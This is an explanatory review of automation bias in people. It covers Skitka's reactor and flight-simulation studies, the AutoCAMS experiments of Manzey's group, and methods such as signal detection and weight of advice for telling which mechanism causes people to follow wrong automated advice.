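# How time pressure and the salience of automated output change the mechanisms of automation bias

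## What automation bias is and what may cause it

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. An automated aid here means a system that alerts a person to something, or recommends a judgement or an action, while the person makes the decision. Examples include cockpit warnings, programs that mark suspicious areas on an X-ray, and language models that propose a diagnosis. People install these aids because they are usually accurate, but when an aid is wrong, a person who relies on it instead of checking will repeat its error.

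The concept of automation bias comes from the aviation psychology of the 1990s. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) apply it to AI systems and to automation in cars, aircraft and missile defence in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They mention only in passing that time constraints, workload and stress can worsen or reduce the bias. The direction of the effect probably depends on what causes the bias, and psychologists have proposed many explanations.

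### A warning that the gauges contradict

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA from about 1998, the psychologist Linda Skitka described a case she gave to students. A shift supervisor at a nuclear power plant hears an alarm from the computer that monitors the reactor. A flashing message warns that the core is overheating because the coolant flow has failed, and it recommends an emergency shutdown. The supervisor's ordinary gauges for core temperature and coolant flow show nothing wrong. A shutdown would dump thousands of gallons of water into the core and could cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours.

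If the gauges are right and the supervisor shuts the reactor down, she makes a commission error, which means following an aid's wrong advice although other available evidence contradicts it. If instead the gauges show overheating but the computer gives no warning, and she does nothing, she makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Both errors also happen outside control rooms. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong reading of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a quarter of cases, although the heart tracing was available to them.

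Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the aid, whether it is right or wrong, and it can be high for good reasons. If the supervisor knows that the computer is right 90% of the time and the gauges 80%, she should side with the computer when they disagree, even though she will sometimes be wrong. Reliance becomes automation bias when a person uses the aid's output in place of evidence they should have checked or given more weight.

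Definitions of automation bias imply different causes. Mosier and Skitka, who coined the term in 1996, described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. Their wording emphasizes the work that a person skips. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a recent article on psychological practice, instead describes people who accept what agrees with the system and discount what contradicts it, which presupposes that they have seen the contrary evidence. The broader definition used here leaves the cause open.

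### Why a person might lean on the aid

Mosier and Skitka offered three explanations for automation bias in 1996. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes them and adds predictions.

One explanation is that people use the aid's answer to save themselves the work of gathering and combining readings. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka said in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On this account, the supervisor orders the shutdown after glancing at only one gauge, or none. Dzindolet and colleagues write that at the extreme a person adopts the aid's answer at once, and in milder cases gives it too much weight. They cite a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than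 pilots who received none. This explanation doesn't require people to have a high opinion of computers, and Dzindolet and colleagues expect that people would use a human adviser's answer as a shortcut in the same way.

The authority explanation does require the supervisor to believe that the computer is more likely to be right than she is, and the more strongly she believes this, the more readily she should follow its message. People seem to hold this belief before they use an aid. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which participants were about to look for a camouflaged soldier in 200 photographs with the help of an imperfect aid. Before seeing any of its output, participants who expected an automated aid predicted that it would make about 14 errors, while those who expected help from a previous participant predicted about 46.

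People weigh their belief in the aid against their view of their own ability. In related experiments, participants saw the aid's answers only after committing to their own, then chose whose answers would earn them a reward. Of those who had learned that the aid had performed far better than they had, 81% still chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that reliance depends on how reliable the aid seems relative to oneself. If that is correct, making an aid more accurate may not increase reliance at all as long as users still think they are better.

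The remaining explanation is diffusion of responsibility. People often put in less effort in a group than they would alone, and a person paired with a computer may treat it as a colleague who is handling the job. The person then stops watching the gauges between alarms, which should mainly cause omission errors. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that the effect will grow with fatigue, boredom and the number of other tasks, and shrink when failure has a severe penalty. They suggest that over-reliance might not exist among soldiers in combat, but their only evidence is some interviews with Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned their automated systems off.

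Direct evidence that off-loading responsibility causes automation bias is limited. In a flight simulation with students, Skitka found that participants who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But she asked them afterwards, and people who had followed the aid for some other reason might well describe it that way. Participants who believed that following the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, so the correlations cannot separate the effect of off-loading responsibility from that of treating the aid as an authority.

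### Where the handling of evidence goes wrong

Effort, authority and responsibility are reasons for relying on an aid, but they do not determine what happens to the gauge readings. A reading can affect the decision only if the supervisor seeks it, perceives it and weighs it. The table traces the false alarm through these three stages.

| Stage | Process | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Non-verification | Never looks at the gauges, and shuts the reactor down |
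| Perceiving | Misperceiving or misremembering | Looks at the gauges, but fails to register the normal reading or recalls it as abnormal |
| Weighing | Discounting | Knows that the gauges read normal, and gives them less weight than the message |
| Weighing | Anchoring | Knows what the gauges read, but settles on a temperature too close to the computer's figure |

Non-verification means acting on the aid's output without checking it against the evidence that would expose the error. The most natural causes are saving effort and feeling less responsible, but people can also stop checking without being lazy or trusting. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, drew on their work with breast-screening software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A more sensitive program usually produces more false marks. Explaining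 each of them away takes time and attention, and a reader may have too little of either left to search the rest of the image. A reader may also have learned, correctly, that areas without a mark seldom contain a cancer, and so search them less and miss the cancers that the program fails to mark.

Failures of perception are easy to overlook because the person seems to have done everything right. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 study of decision support for clinicians, notes earlier findings that people who verify less make more commission errors, as non-verification predicts. It also cites experiments in which participants followed wrong advice after opening enough information to expose it, an effect researchers call looking-but-not-seeing. In the control room, the supervisor looks at the temperature gauge while still thinking about the alarm. Or she takes the reading in,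 but a minute later misremembers the needle as being in the red because she expects that from an overheating core.

In discounting, a person perceives the evidence correctly but gives it too little weight. The supervisor knows that the gauges read normal but shuts down anyway, perhaps because she supposes they have stuck. The obvious reason is the authority she gives the automation. A related process can produce omission errors. Alberdi and colleagues describe a reader who sees a moderately suspicious feature and, working alone, would have recalled the patient. With the software running, she waits for it to mark the feature and lets the feature pass when it doesn't. Alberdi and colleagues call this a raised diagnostic threshold and point out that it can be a sensible response when a service can handle only a limited number of recalls.

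Anchoring requires an answer that can take intermediate values, which a bare alarm does not offer. Suppose the message had given a core temperature of 700 degrees while the gauges showed 300. A supervisor who starts from 700 and adjusts downwards may stop at 500, because each adjustment feels like a concession to the gauges and she runs out of reasons to adjust further. The characteristic sign of anchoring is that her estimate would shift with the computer's figure even if the gauges were unchanged.

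The same reason can lead to different processes. A supervisor who believes the computer has superior authority may not check the gauges, or may check them and overrule what she finds. The same process can also have different reasons, since she may not check because of laziness, trust, overload or a reasonable guess about where problems are likely to be. Knowing that she trusts the system therefore does not tell us whether she skipped the gauge readings or read and overruled them.

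### Display and belief

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed much of this work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They say people over-rely on decision aids (which the field calls "misuse") because automated cues are usually very salient and because people give them more authority than other sources. Salience is how strongly information draws attention through its look, sound, position or timing, regardless of its diagnostic value.

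Salience is a property of the display. The flashing message and the siren get the supervisor's attention whatever she thinks of the computer, while she has to choose to look at the gauges. The same message in small grey type in a log would attract much less attention, even if her opinion of the system hadn't changed. The output's authority depends on what she believes about the system, so it can change while the display stays the same. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI-based personnel selection, cites earlier experiments in which users who had encountered the system's errors during training checked its output more afterwards.

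The two reasons therefore suggest different remedies. If the supervisor errs because the message draws her attention away from the gauges, making the gauges equally prominent should prevent many of her errors. If she errs because she thinks the computer is more reliable, prominent gauges will mostly help her see the readings more clearly, but she will still overrule them. The two reasons can also work together, since a loud warning from a trusted system both attracts her attention and seems reliable to her.

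Parasuraman and Manzey's own model gives attention the central role. Researchers had treated automation bias separately from complacency, roughly the habit of monitoring an automated system too little, and had thought of the bias as a flaw in decision-making. The review argues that the two overlap and that both depend on attention. They arise, on this account, from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias affects experts and teams too, and the review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it. (The findings on experience of errors suggest that some training can still reduce it.)

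The attention model fits the data on multiple tasks well, but so do its rivals. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants over-relied on an automated monitoring system only when they had two further tasks to perform by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute this to competition for attention. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute it to motivation, arguing that each extra task makes effort more burdensome, so people put less of it into checking. The word "attention" also covers both the supervisor who never looks at the gauges and the one who stares at them without taking them in, and these two problems need different remedies.

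### What would make one mechanism dominant

With this many candidates, asking which of them causes automation bias is unlikely to get anywhere. A better question is which of them causes most of the errors in a given task. The dominant mechanism is the process that accounts for the largest share, and the way to make that testable is to ask what would happen without it. Let *E* be the error rate in a task, and *E*₋ₘ the rate once something has removed process *m* and left the rest alone. The share that depends on *m* is then

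(*E* − *E*₋ₘ) / *E*.

In the clearest case, removing the dominant mechanism eliminates most of the errors.

Two imaginary control rooms each have 40 needless shutdowns per 100 false alarms. In the first, the gauges are on a panel behind the supervisor. When a new rule requires her to read them aloud before any shutdown, needless shutdowns fall from 40 to 8, so failing to check the gauges accounted for 80% of the errors. In the second room, the gauges are beside the computer's message and supervisors already read them, so the same rule only reduces needless shutdowns to 36. After a month of being shown how often the computer is wrong, those supervisors make 10 needless shutdowns. An auditor who compared only the original error rates would have called the rooms identical and might have prescribed the same rule for both.

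The shares need not add up to 100%. Some errors require two processes at once, as when a supervisor skips the gauges only because she is overloaded and also trusts the automation. Removing either process would have prevented the error. In other cases, a second process would cause the error if the first were removed. A rule that makes the supervisor check the gauges achieves nothing if she then discounts what she sees. Alberdi and colleagues similarly warn designers that blocking one damaging mechanism may bring no benefit because another may predominate. They argue that the importance of each mechanism varies between systems, between users of one system and between the cases that a single user handles.

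Real tasks also differ in how much room they leave for seeking further evidence. The pilots in the 1994 study could have generated more flight plans on their screens but did so less once the aid had supplied one, which looks like a failure to seek evidence. The soldier-spotting task leaves little room for this. In the version that Dzindolet and colleagues describe in most detail, each photograph appeared for about three quarters of a second, and participants knew the aid's verdict before giving their own answer. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. They could take as long as they liked to answer, but they could not look at the photograph again. Most of the aid's influence must therefore have been on what they thought they had seen, or on how far they trusted it. Error counts alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

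## How to tell which mechanism produced an error

If ten supervisors respond to the same false alarm by shutting down their reactors, an investigator who has only the shutdown records can't tell which of them ignored the gauges, which read the gauges but trusted the alarm instead, and which glanced at the gauges and misread them. With more records of this kind, the investigator could estimate the error rate more precisely but still couldn't identify the cause.

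The problem appears in Skitka's flight simulation with 80 students, half of whom had a monitoring aid that indicated when to respond to events on the screen. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges and map never were. Six of the aid's directives contradicted the instruments. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six, and only one student followed none, even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. They guessed that about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

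These students may have sided with the fallible aid because they never looked at the infallible gauge, because they misread it, or because they read it correctly and trusted the aid anyway. Researchers can't rule out the last explanation by assuming that people weigh evidence sensibly, because that is what's in doubt. To find out what happened, they have to record something besides the final answer.

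### Which evidence people opened

The most direct way to detect non-verification is to hide the evidence until the person asks for it. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin did this with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, which normally runs itself. When a part such as a valve fails, a red alarm lights up, a clock starts, and an automated aid proposes a diagnosis. The operator must then send the right repair order. Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stay hidden until the operator clicks on them. Each click reveals one item for ten seconds and is recorded in a log. Two side tasks also take up the operator's time: recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and responding to an icon that appears about twice a minute.

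A log of the operator's checks is hard to interpret without a list of the checks she should have made, so the researchers worked out which checks would settle whether the diagnosis of each fault was right. The simplest faults needed two readings, harder ones three or four, and the hardest two readings plus two test interventions in the system. The operator's score is the share of these necessary checks that she makes between the alarm and her first repair order.

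Bahner, Hueper and Manzey introduced this measure in 2008. In their experiment, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey published another experiment that year, in which 75% did. Most of those who erred had skipped necessary checks, and only a minority of the participants who had checked everything erred. These results suggested that non-verification was the dominant mechanism.

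In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students and tested their knowledge of the faults. Fourteen then worked without an aid, while the other 42 had one of three versions of it, which differed in how much of the repair they automated. The researchers warned these 42 that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours of work, and then a wrong one.

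Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed it when it was wrong. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault, so it was not too hard to find. Only seven of the 18 who erred had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong but followed it anyway. Students who caught the error had not checked significantly more than students who missed it.

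But students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept the same pace as on earlier faults. Manzey and colleagues infer that the students who missed the error had looked at the values without taking them in, since anyone who noticed a contradiction would have stopped to think about it. That is plausible, but a student who saw an odd value and immediately blamed a broken sensor (one of the faults that AutoCAMS can produce) would hardly have slowed down either. Manzey and colleagues themselves considered the data inconclusive.

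A click log therefore shows whether a person opened a reading, but not what she did with it during the ten seconds or less that it was on her screen. If the click is missing, she did not see the reading, but this does not prove that skipping the check caused the error. She might have misread or overruled the reading if she had opened it.

Hiding the readings also makes checking more laborious than glancing at a gauge, so participants may fail to verify more often than they would in a real control room. The AutoCAMS students checked less when checking took more effort. With a reliable aid, they made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Students whose aid would carry out the entire repair were the most likely to skip the laborious test interventions.

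### Where people looked

In most workplaces the gauges are in plain view, so nobody has to click to see them. Researchers can then use an eye tracker, which records where a person looks, in what order and for how long. They can see whether a supervisor looked at the coolant gauge before she ordered the shutdown, only afterwards, or never. If she never looked near it, the reading probably played no part in her decision, although people can notice a large needle or a coloured lamp at the edge of their vision.

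However, looking at information, like clicking on it, doesn't prove that a person took it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which pilots looked at the flight-management system's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong. This is another case of looking-but-not-seeing, which psychologists also call inattentional blindness.

The length of a glance helps somewhat in identifying the mechanism. In a 2008 study of pilots by Schriver and colleagues, experts gave more attention to the relevant instruments when there was a failure, and greater attention was associated with more accurate decisions. But a supervisor who looks at a gauge for a long time could be weighing the reading against the alarm or thinking about the evacuation plan. Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at the evidence, but it is much less useful for telling whether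 they misperceived it or discounted it.

### What people remember

Those two groups differ in what they know, so one way to tell them apart is to ask them. Manzey and colleagues did this in their second experiment, with 88 new students and the most highly automated version of the aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other.

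They could sort the errors by combining the answers with the click log. Students who had not opened everything had failed to verify. Those who had opened everything but could not report the contradiction had looked without seeing it, and those who could report it had discounted it. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already described the same experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

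Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything, and four had opened everything but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much too low. Only one student knew about all the contradictory readings and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

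Taken at face value, these results attribute 55% of the errors to non-verification, 36% to misperceiving or misremembering, and 9% to discounting. With only 11 errors, reclassifying one student changes a share by nine percentage points. The shares also differ from the counterfactual shares that define a dominant mechanism, because some of the six students in the non-verification group might have misperceived or misremembered the information even if they had been forced to make every check. A rule enforcing complete checks could therefore have prevented at most 55% of this group's errors.

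A second difficulty is that people's decisions affect their memories. A student who rejected the diagnosis because of the low nitrogen flow had good reason to remember it. A student who accepted the diagnosis might have noticed the low flow, dismissed it, and a minute later remembered a normal value because it fitted his decision. The researchers would have classified him as looking without seeing, although he had seen the evidence and discounted it.

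Professional pilots can misremember evidence too. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated routes. During the simulation, a message falsely reported an engine fire while the other indicators showed none. Every pilot shut the engine down, and 67% later recalled at least one further sign of fire that had not been present.

These pilots were remembering what a burning engine should have looked like, but the study cannot show when the false memory formed. A pilot might have believed at the time that he saw a high temperature, which would be a failure of perception. Or he might have looked only at the message and filled in the rest when the researchers asked him to explain himself, in which case the mechanism was non-verification. For accident investigators, a pilot's sincere report that he checked the instruments is therefore weak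 evidence that he did.

Researchers can measure perception closer to when it happens by freezing the simulation before the person decides and asking her for the reading. But she learns from the question that the reading matters, so she may handle the next alarm more carefully than she otherwise would.

The same study also shows how hard it is to infer causes from attitudes. Telling pilots they would be accountable for their performance did not significantly change it, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may lead pilots to verify more, or careful pilots may just tend to describe themselves as accountable.

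### Sensitivity and response criterion

Luggage screeners and radiologists base each yes-or-no decision on a single image rather than on readings they open one by one, and they make hundreds of similar decisions. Researchers can therefore learn something from the pattern of answers by using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty.

The theory starts from two proportions. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of bags containing a weapon that the screener flags, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of harmless bags that she flags. It supposes that each bag gives her an impression of some strength, that weapons give stronger impressions on average, and that she flags every bag whose impression exceeds a threshold. If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, then

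*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the two curves, so it measures how well she can tell weapons from harmless objects. The response criterion, *c*, is the position of her threshold. At zero she favours neither answer, and a negative value means that she flags bags on weaker evidence.

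A hypothetical screener first works alone, then receives an aid that marks suspicious bags. The table shows how she might decide on marked bags in three cases.

| Situation | Weapons flagged | Harmless bags flagged | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Demands less evidence when the aid marks a bag | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Takes in less of the image | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
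| Accepts one mark in five without looking | 87% | 33% | 1.6 | −0.3 |

With the aid, the screener wrongly flags about a third of the harmless bags it has marked, whichever mechanism is responsible. An auditor who counted only those errors would see no difference, but measuring her sensitivity and criterion would reveal one. If she demands less evidence before flagging a bag, only her criterion shifts, because she still gets as much information from the image as before. Discounting would produce this pattern. Alberdi and colleagues described the opposite shift in mammogram readers, who raised their diagnostic threshold for images without a mark. A screener who searches hastily or looks at the image without taking it in loses sensitivity instead.

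Skipping the image is harder to recognise. In the last row, the screener judges four marked bags in five as she did alone, and agrees with the aid on the fifth without looking at the image. Both her sensitivity and her criterion shift. An analyst who reported only the criterion would say that she had become too willing to flag bags, although she was no more willing than before to flag the bags she looked at. The measures describe only her pattern of answers, which more than one process can produce.

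These measures also need many trials, which rules them out for experiments like AutoCAMS, where the aid fails only once or twice. The analyst has to calculate them separately for marked and unmarked bags. If all the bags are pooled, a screener who just copies a very accurate aid will appear to be very good at spotting threats without it.

A shifted criterion isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Suppose half of all bags in a test contain a weapon, but three-quarters of the marked ones do. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the best criterion for a marked bag is the natural logarithm of the odds against a weapon, divided by *d*′. With a *d*′ of 2, that is ln(1/3) / 2, or about −0.55. The screener who moved to −0.5 was using the aid almost optimally, even though the change nearly doubled her false alarms.

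### How far advice moves an estimate

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the aid moves it. They ask for an initial estimate, show the aid's advice, and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is

(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells, sees an aid's estimate of 40%, and revises hers to 32%. The weight of advice is (32 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.6, so she moved 60% of the way to the aid's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight falls below 0 if she moves away from the aid's estimate and rises above 1 if she overshoots it.

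*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which used measures of this kind with pathologists, includes some figures for comparison. People move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and general practitioners judging cancer risk with an AI aid moved about 54%. Moving halfway is usually reasonable if the advice is well intentioned, independent of one's own estimate and about as accurate. A weight of 0.6, which means moving 60% of the way, might therefore be too high for a poor aid and too low for a very good one.

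The formula is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the pathologist first says 39%, sees 40% and ends at 42%, her weight of advice is 3, although she has barely changed her mind. If her first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined. Researchers often cut off values outside the range from 0 to 1, which hides cases where people move past the advice.

One alternative divides the distance she moved by the sum of that distance and her remaining distance from the advice. It gives 12 / (12 + 8) = 0.6 in the original example and is always between 0 and 1. But it ignores direction, so a pathologist who starts at 20%, sees 40% and moves to 60% gets the same score, 0.67, as one who stops at about 33%.

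A regression over many estimates avoids dividing by tiny gaps between the initial estimate and the advice. It treats each final estimate as a weighted average of the two and finds the weights that fit best. But because the pathologist and the aid judge the same image, their estimates tend to rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which of them her final answer followed.

We can't tell from these calculations why she changed her estimate. She may have gone back to the image and found tumour cells she had overlooked, which is what a good aid should prompt. She may have trusted the aid and discounted her own count. She may also have anchored on the aid's figure, but this procedure is poorly suited to showing that, because she started from her own. If she adjusted too little from any figure, it may well have been her original 20%.

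To test for anchoring better, the researcher can vary the aid's figure while keeping the image the same, and show the figure before the person reading the image has formed a view. The researcher can also separate anchoring from trust by telling her that the figure is meaningless. If she follows the aid's figures only because she trusts the aid, she should ignore this one. Anchoring could still affect her estimate, since Tversky and Kahneman found in their 1974 work on judgement that even irrelevant numbers pulled people's estimates towards them.

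Weight of advice also doesn't show whether a change made the estimate more accurate. If the correct figure was 35%, the move from 20% to 32% was an improvement. Researchers can account for this by counting negative consultations, which are cases where a person's first answer was correct, the aid's advice was wrong, and the person changed to a wrong answer. For numerical estimates, they need a cut-off, and an estimate counts as correct if it falls on the same side as the true value. Rosbach and colleagues use 25%, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. If the true share was 22%, the pathologist's initial 20% was correct but the advice of 40% and her final 32% were wrong, so her change was a negative consultation.

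This measure is valuable because the first answer shows that the person could get the case right without help, so ignorance is a less likely explanation than it would be for an ordinary error. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues in which negative consultation rates were 6% to 11% in several medical fields.

Such rates depend heavily on the cut-off and the denominator. With a cut-off of 25%, a pathologist who sees advice of 40% and moves from 24% to 26% counts as a case, although her weight of advice is only 0.125. A pathologist who sees advice of 30% and moves from 5% to 24% does not count, although her weight of advice is 0.76. Eight negative consultations in 100 cases make a rate of 8%, but if the aid was wrong and the doctor initially right in only 20 of those cases, she gave way in 40% of the cases where she could have.

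In both advice measures, the person commits to an answer before she sees the aid's output, so she has already inspected the image at least once. A clinician who sees the output first may never inspect the image properly. These experiments could therefore understate non-verification in clinics where the aid's answer is on the screen from the start.

### How much checking is enough

All these methods can show that people checked little, but in 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers had often failed to establish that people checked too little. An operator watching several systems should look most often at those most likely to fail. She should therefore seldom look at a very reliable system, and she will miss some of its rare failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. In their view, researchers must work out how often an ideal operator would have checked before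 they can call her complacent.

A simple calculation shows the force of this. Let *p* be the probability that the aid is wrong, *L* the loss that a check would prevent if it is, and *k* the cost of checking. A check that always exposes the error is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *k*.

If checking a diagnosis takes 10 seconds and a wrong repair wastes 120, checking saves time overall only if the aid is wrong more than once in 12 diagnoses. If the aid errs once in 20, an operator who cares only about time should accept every diagnosis without checking. For the pilots who saw the false fire message, checking would be worthwhile even if false warnings were very rare, because looking at the engine instruments takes seconds and shutting down a healthy engine in flight is serious.

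The Berlin group responded with a list of necessary checks, which gave them a standard that did not depend on whether the operator erred. Over the session, students in the first experiment opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful for testing a diagnosis, mostly because they had learned to leave out those they didn't need. They kept making about 93.5% of the necessary checks throughout. Without the list, the decline would have looked like growing complacency.

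This answers only part of the objection. The list covers what an operator must check to be certain of a diagnosis, but certainty may not be worth the time it takes. The AutoCAMS students fell short of this standard, and it was fair to hold them to it because the researchers had told them to verify every diagnosis. In an ordinary workplace, an auditor would have to justify the standard from the aid's error rate, the harm a mistake would cause and the time checking takes from other work.

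The students who opened every reading and still missed the contradiction are harder to defend as rational, because they had already put in the time and clicks needed to check and gained nothing from it. Perhaps they opened the readings because they had been told to, and saved effort by thinking less about what they read.

The students' checking did not simply follow their current trust in the aid. In the second experiment, half of them saw the aid fail at the start of the session. At the end, 2 of these 44 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. In the longer, two-hour session, students who saw the early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks, and the others made 92.0%. The early failure also lowered students' trust in the aid. Their trust ratings slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but they did not check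 less, so a trust questionnaire would not have reliably shown who was still verifying the diagnoses.

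## What people do when automated and other evidence are equally visible

In a report to NASA from about 1998, Skitka examined whether people follow a wrong automated aid because they don't check the contrary evidence or because they see it and trust the aid anyway. She compared her flight simulation with three written scenarios in which students could not overlook the contradiction. Participants in the simulation followed the aid's wrong directives about two-thirds of the time, while students given the scenarios showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make these commission errors because they fail to check the other evidence.

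The scenarios are good evidence that people do not automatically discount what a gauge shows, but weaker evidence about salience, because a page of text differs from a simulator in many ways besides what stands out.

### The simulated flights

Each of the 80 students flew eight trials of just over eight minutes on a 14-inch screen divided into quarters. In the top right, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on their aircraft's symbol. This task ran continuously and needed the most attention. The bottom right showed a map, and they had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a coloured triangle. The bottom left showed gauges, each with its own button to press when the gauge entered a red zone. If they did nothing, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. For half of the students, an automated aid in the top left, directly above the gauges, announced events and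 recommended responses.

The aid usually showed students where to look, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups had the same tracking task and the same time to respond, so workload alone does not explain the difference.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, and the others averaged 83.68. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the averages were 83.03 and 71.85. But students with the aid did not track the circle significantly better, and they rated the task just as difficult. If they ignored the gauges to concentrate on tracking, they gained little from doing so.

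Students made an average of 3.92 commission errors in the remaining six events. Eighteen of the 39 students in this analysis followed at least five of the six wrong directives.

Overtrust, meaning a belief that the aid was more accurate than it was, can't explain the errors of students who noticed that the aid and a gauge disagreed. The students put the aid's accuracy at about 82%, well below the true figure, and all 40 students with the aid recalled that the other instruments were always accurate. A student who went by reliability would therefore have sided with the gauge, whether she thought the aid was 82% or 99% accurate.

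Trust could still have discouraged them from looking. Someone busy with a joystick may decide that an aid that is right four times in five is good enough to follow without checking the gauges. That decision takes only moderate trust, and it depends on whether checking seems worth the effort rather than on a belief that the computer is more accurate than the instruments.

The differences between students are harder to interpret. Those who thought the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), although Skitka's text describes the relationship the other way round. These students may have checked the gauges more because they trusted the aid less. But students who checked more for other reasons would also have caught more of the aid's mistakes, and so given a higher estimate of its wrong directives afterwards.

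### Three conflicts on paper

For the scenarios, Skitka described similar conflicts in writing, so that nobody had to look for the contrary evidence.

In the airplane scenario, students imagined that they were pilots who had just heard a bang and could smell smoke. A flashing computer message said that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Students had to state correctly what each source recommended. They then chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the situation. The accuracy of the computer and of the gauges varied independently (50%, 80% or 90%), and the nearest airport was either close or far away.

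The car and nuclear scenarios followed the same procedure with different students, though the nuclear one used only the 80% and 90% levels. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

| Scenario | Students | Conflict | Risk that varied | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 70 | Each source blames a different engine | Distance to the nearest airport | 0.01 |
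| Car | 69 | One source reports engine trouble, the other reports none | Safety of the area where the driver would stop | −0.01 |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | One source reports an overheating core, the other reports none | Whether carrying on could release radioactivity | 0.04 |

Each source was the more reliable one equally often, so students who didn't care where the information came from should have averaged about zero. All three averages were close to zero. Based on the spread of the scores, a 95% confidence interval for the share of choices that followed the computer is about 46% to 55% in the airplane scenario, which is consistent with only a small preference. In the nuclear scenario it is about 44% to 60%, so a moderate preference for the computer remains possible.

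When one source in the airplane scenario was more reliable, most students followed it, regardless of which source it was or how far away the airport was. When the two were equally reliable, students slightly favored the computer, but the difference was not significant.

Individual scores in the airplane scenario clustered around −0.33 and +0.33 instead of around zero. Skitka took this to mean that some students systematically preferred the gauges and others the computer. But students may have used their preferred source only to break ties. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. A student who always chose the more reliable source, and sided with the computer in every tie, would have followed the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, for a score of exactly +0.33. A student who sided with the gauges in every tie but otherwise did the same would have scored −0.33.

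Personality did little to explain who favoured the computer. Each scenario produced one weak correlation with a personality scale, but it was a different scale each time, so these may be chance findings.

### A preference for doing something

In earlier simulations by Skitka's group, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges generally indicated that the student should do nothing or do something else. Students who simply preferred to act when unsure would therefore have seemed to defer to the computer. The airplane scenario avoids this problem because the computer and the gauges both indicated that the student should turn off an engine. The car and nuclear scenarios tested for the preference directly. For half of the students, the computer raised the alarm and the gauges showed nothing wrong, and for the other half this was reversed.

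In the nuclear scenario, the average score was +0.36 when the computer indicated that a shutdown was needed and −0.38 when the gauges did. Students therefore followed the computer in 68% of choices in the first case and the gauges in 69% in the second. They favoured whichever source indicated a shutdown, and did so about equally for both. An experimenter who had tested only the first case would have reported a strong automation bias.

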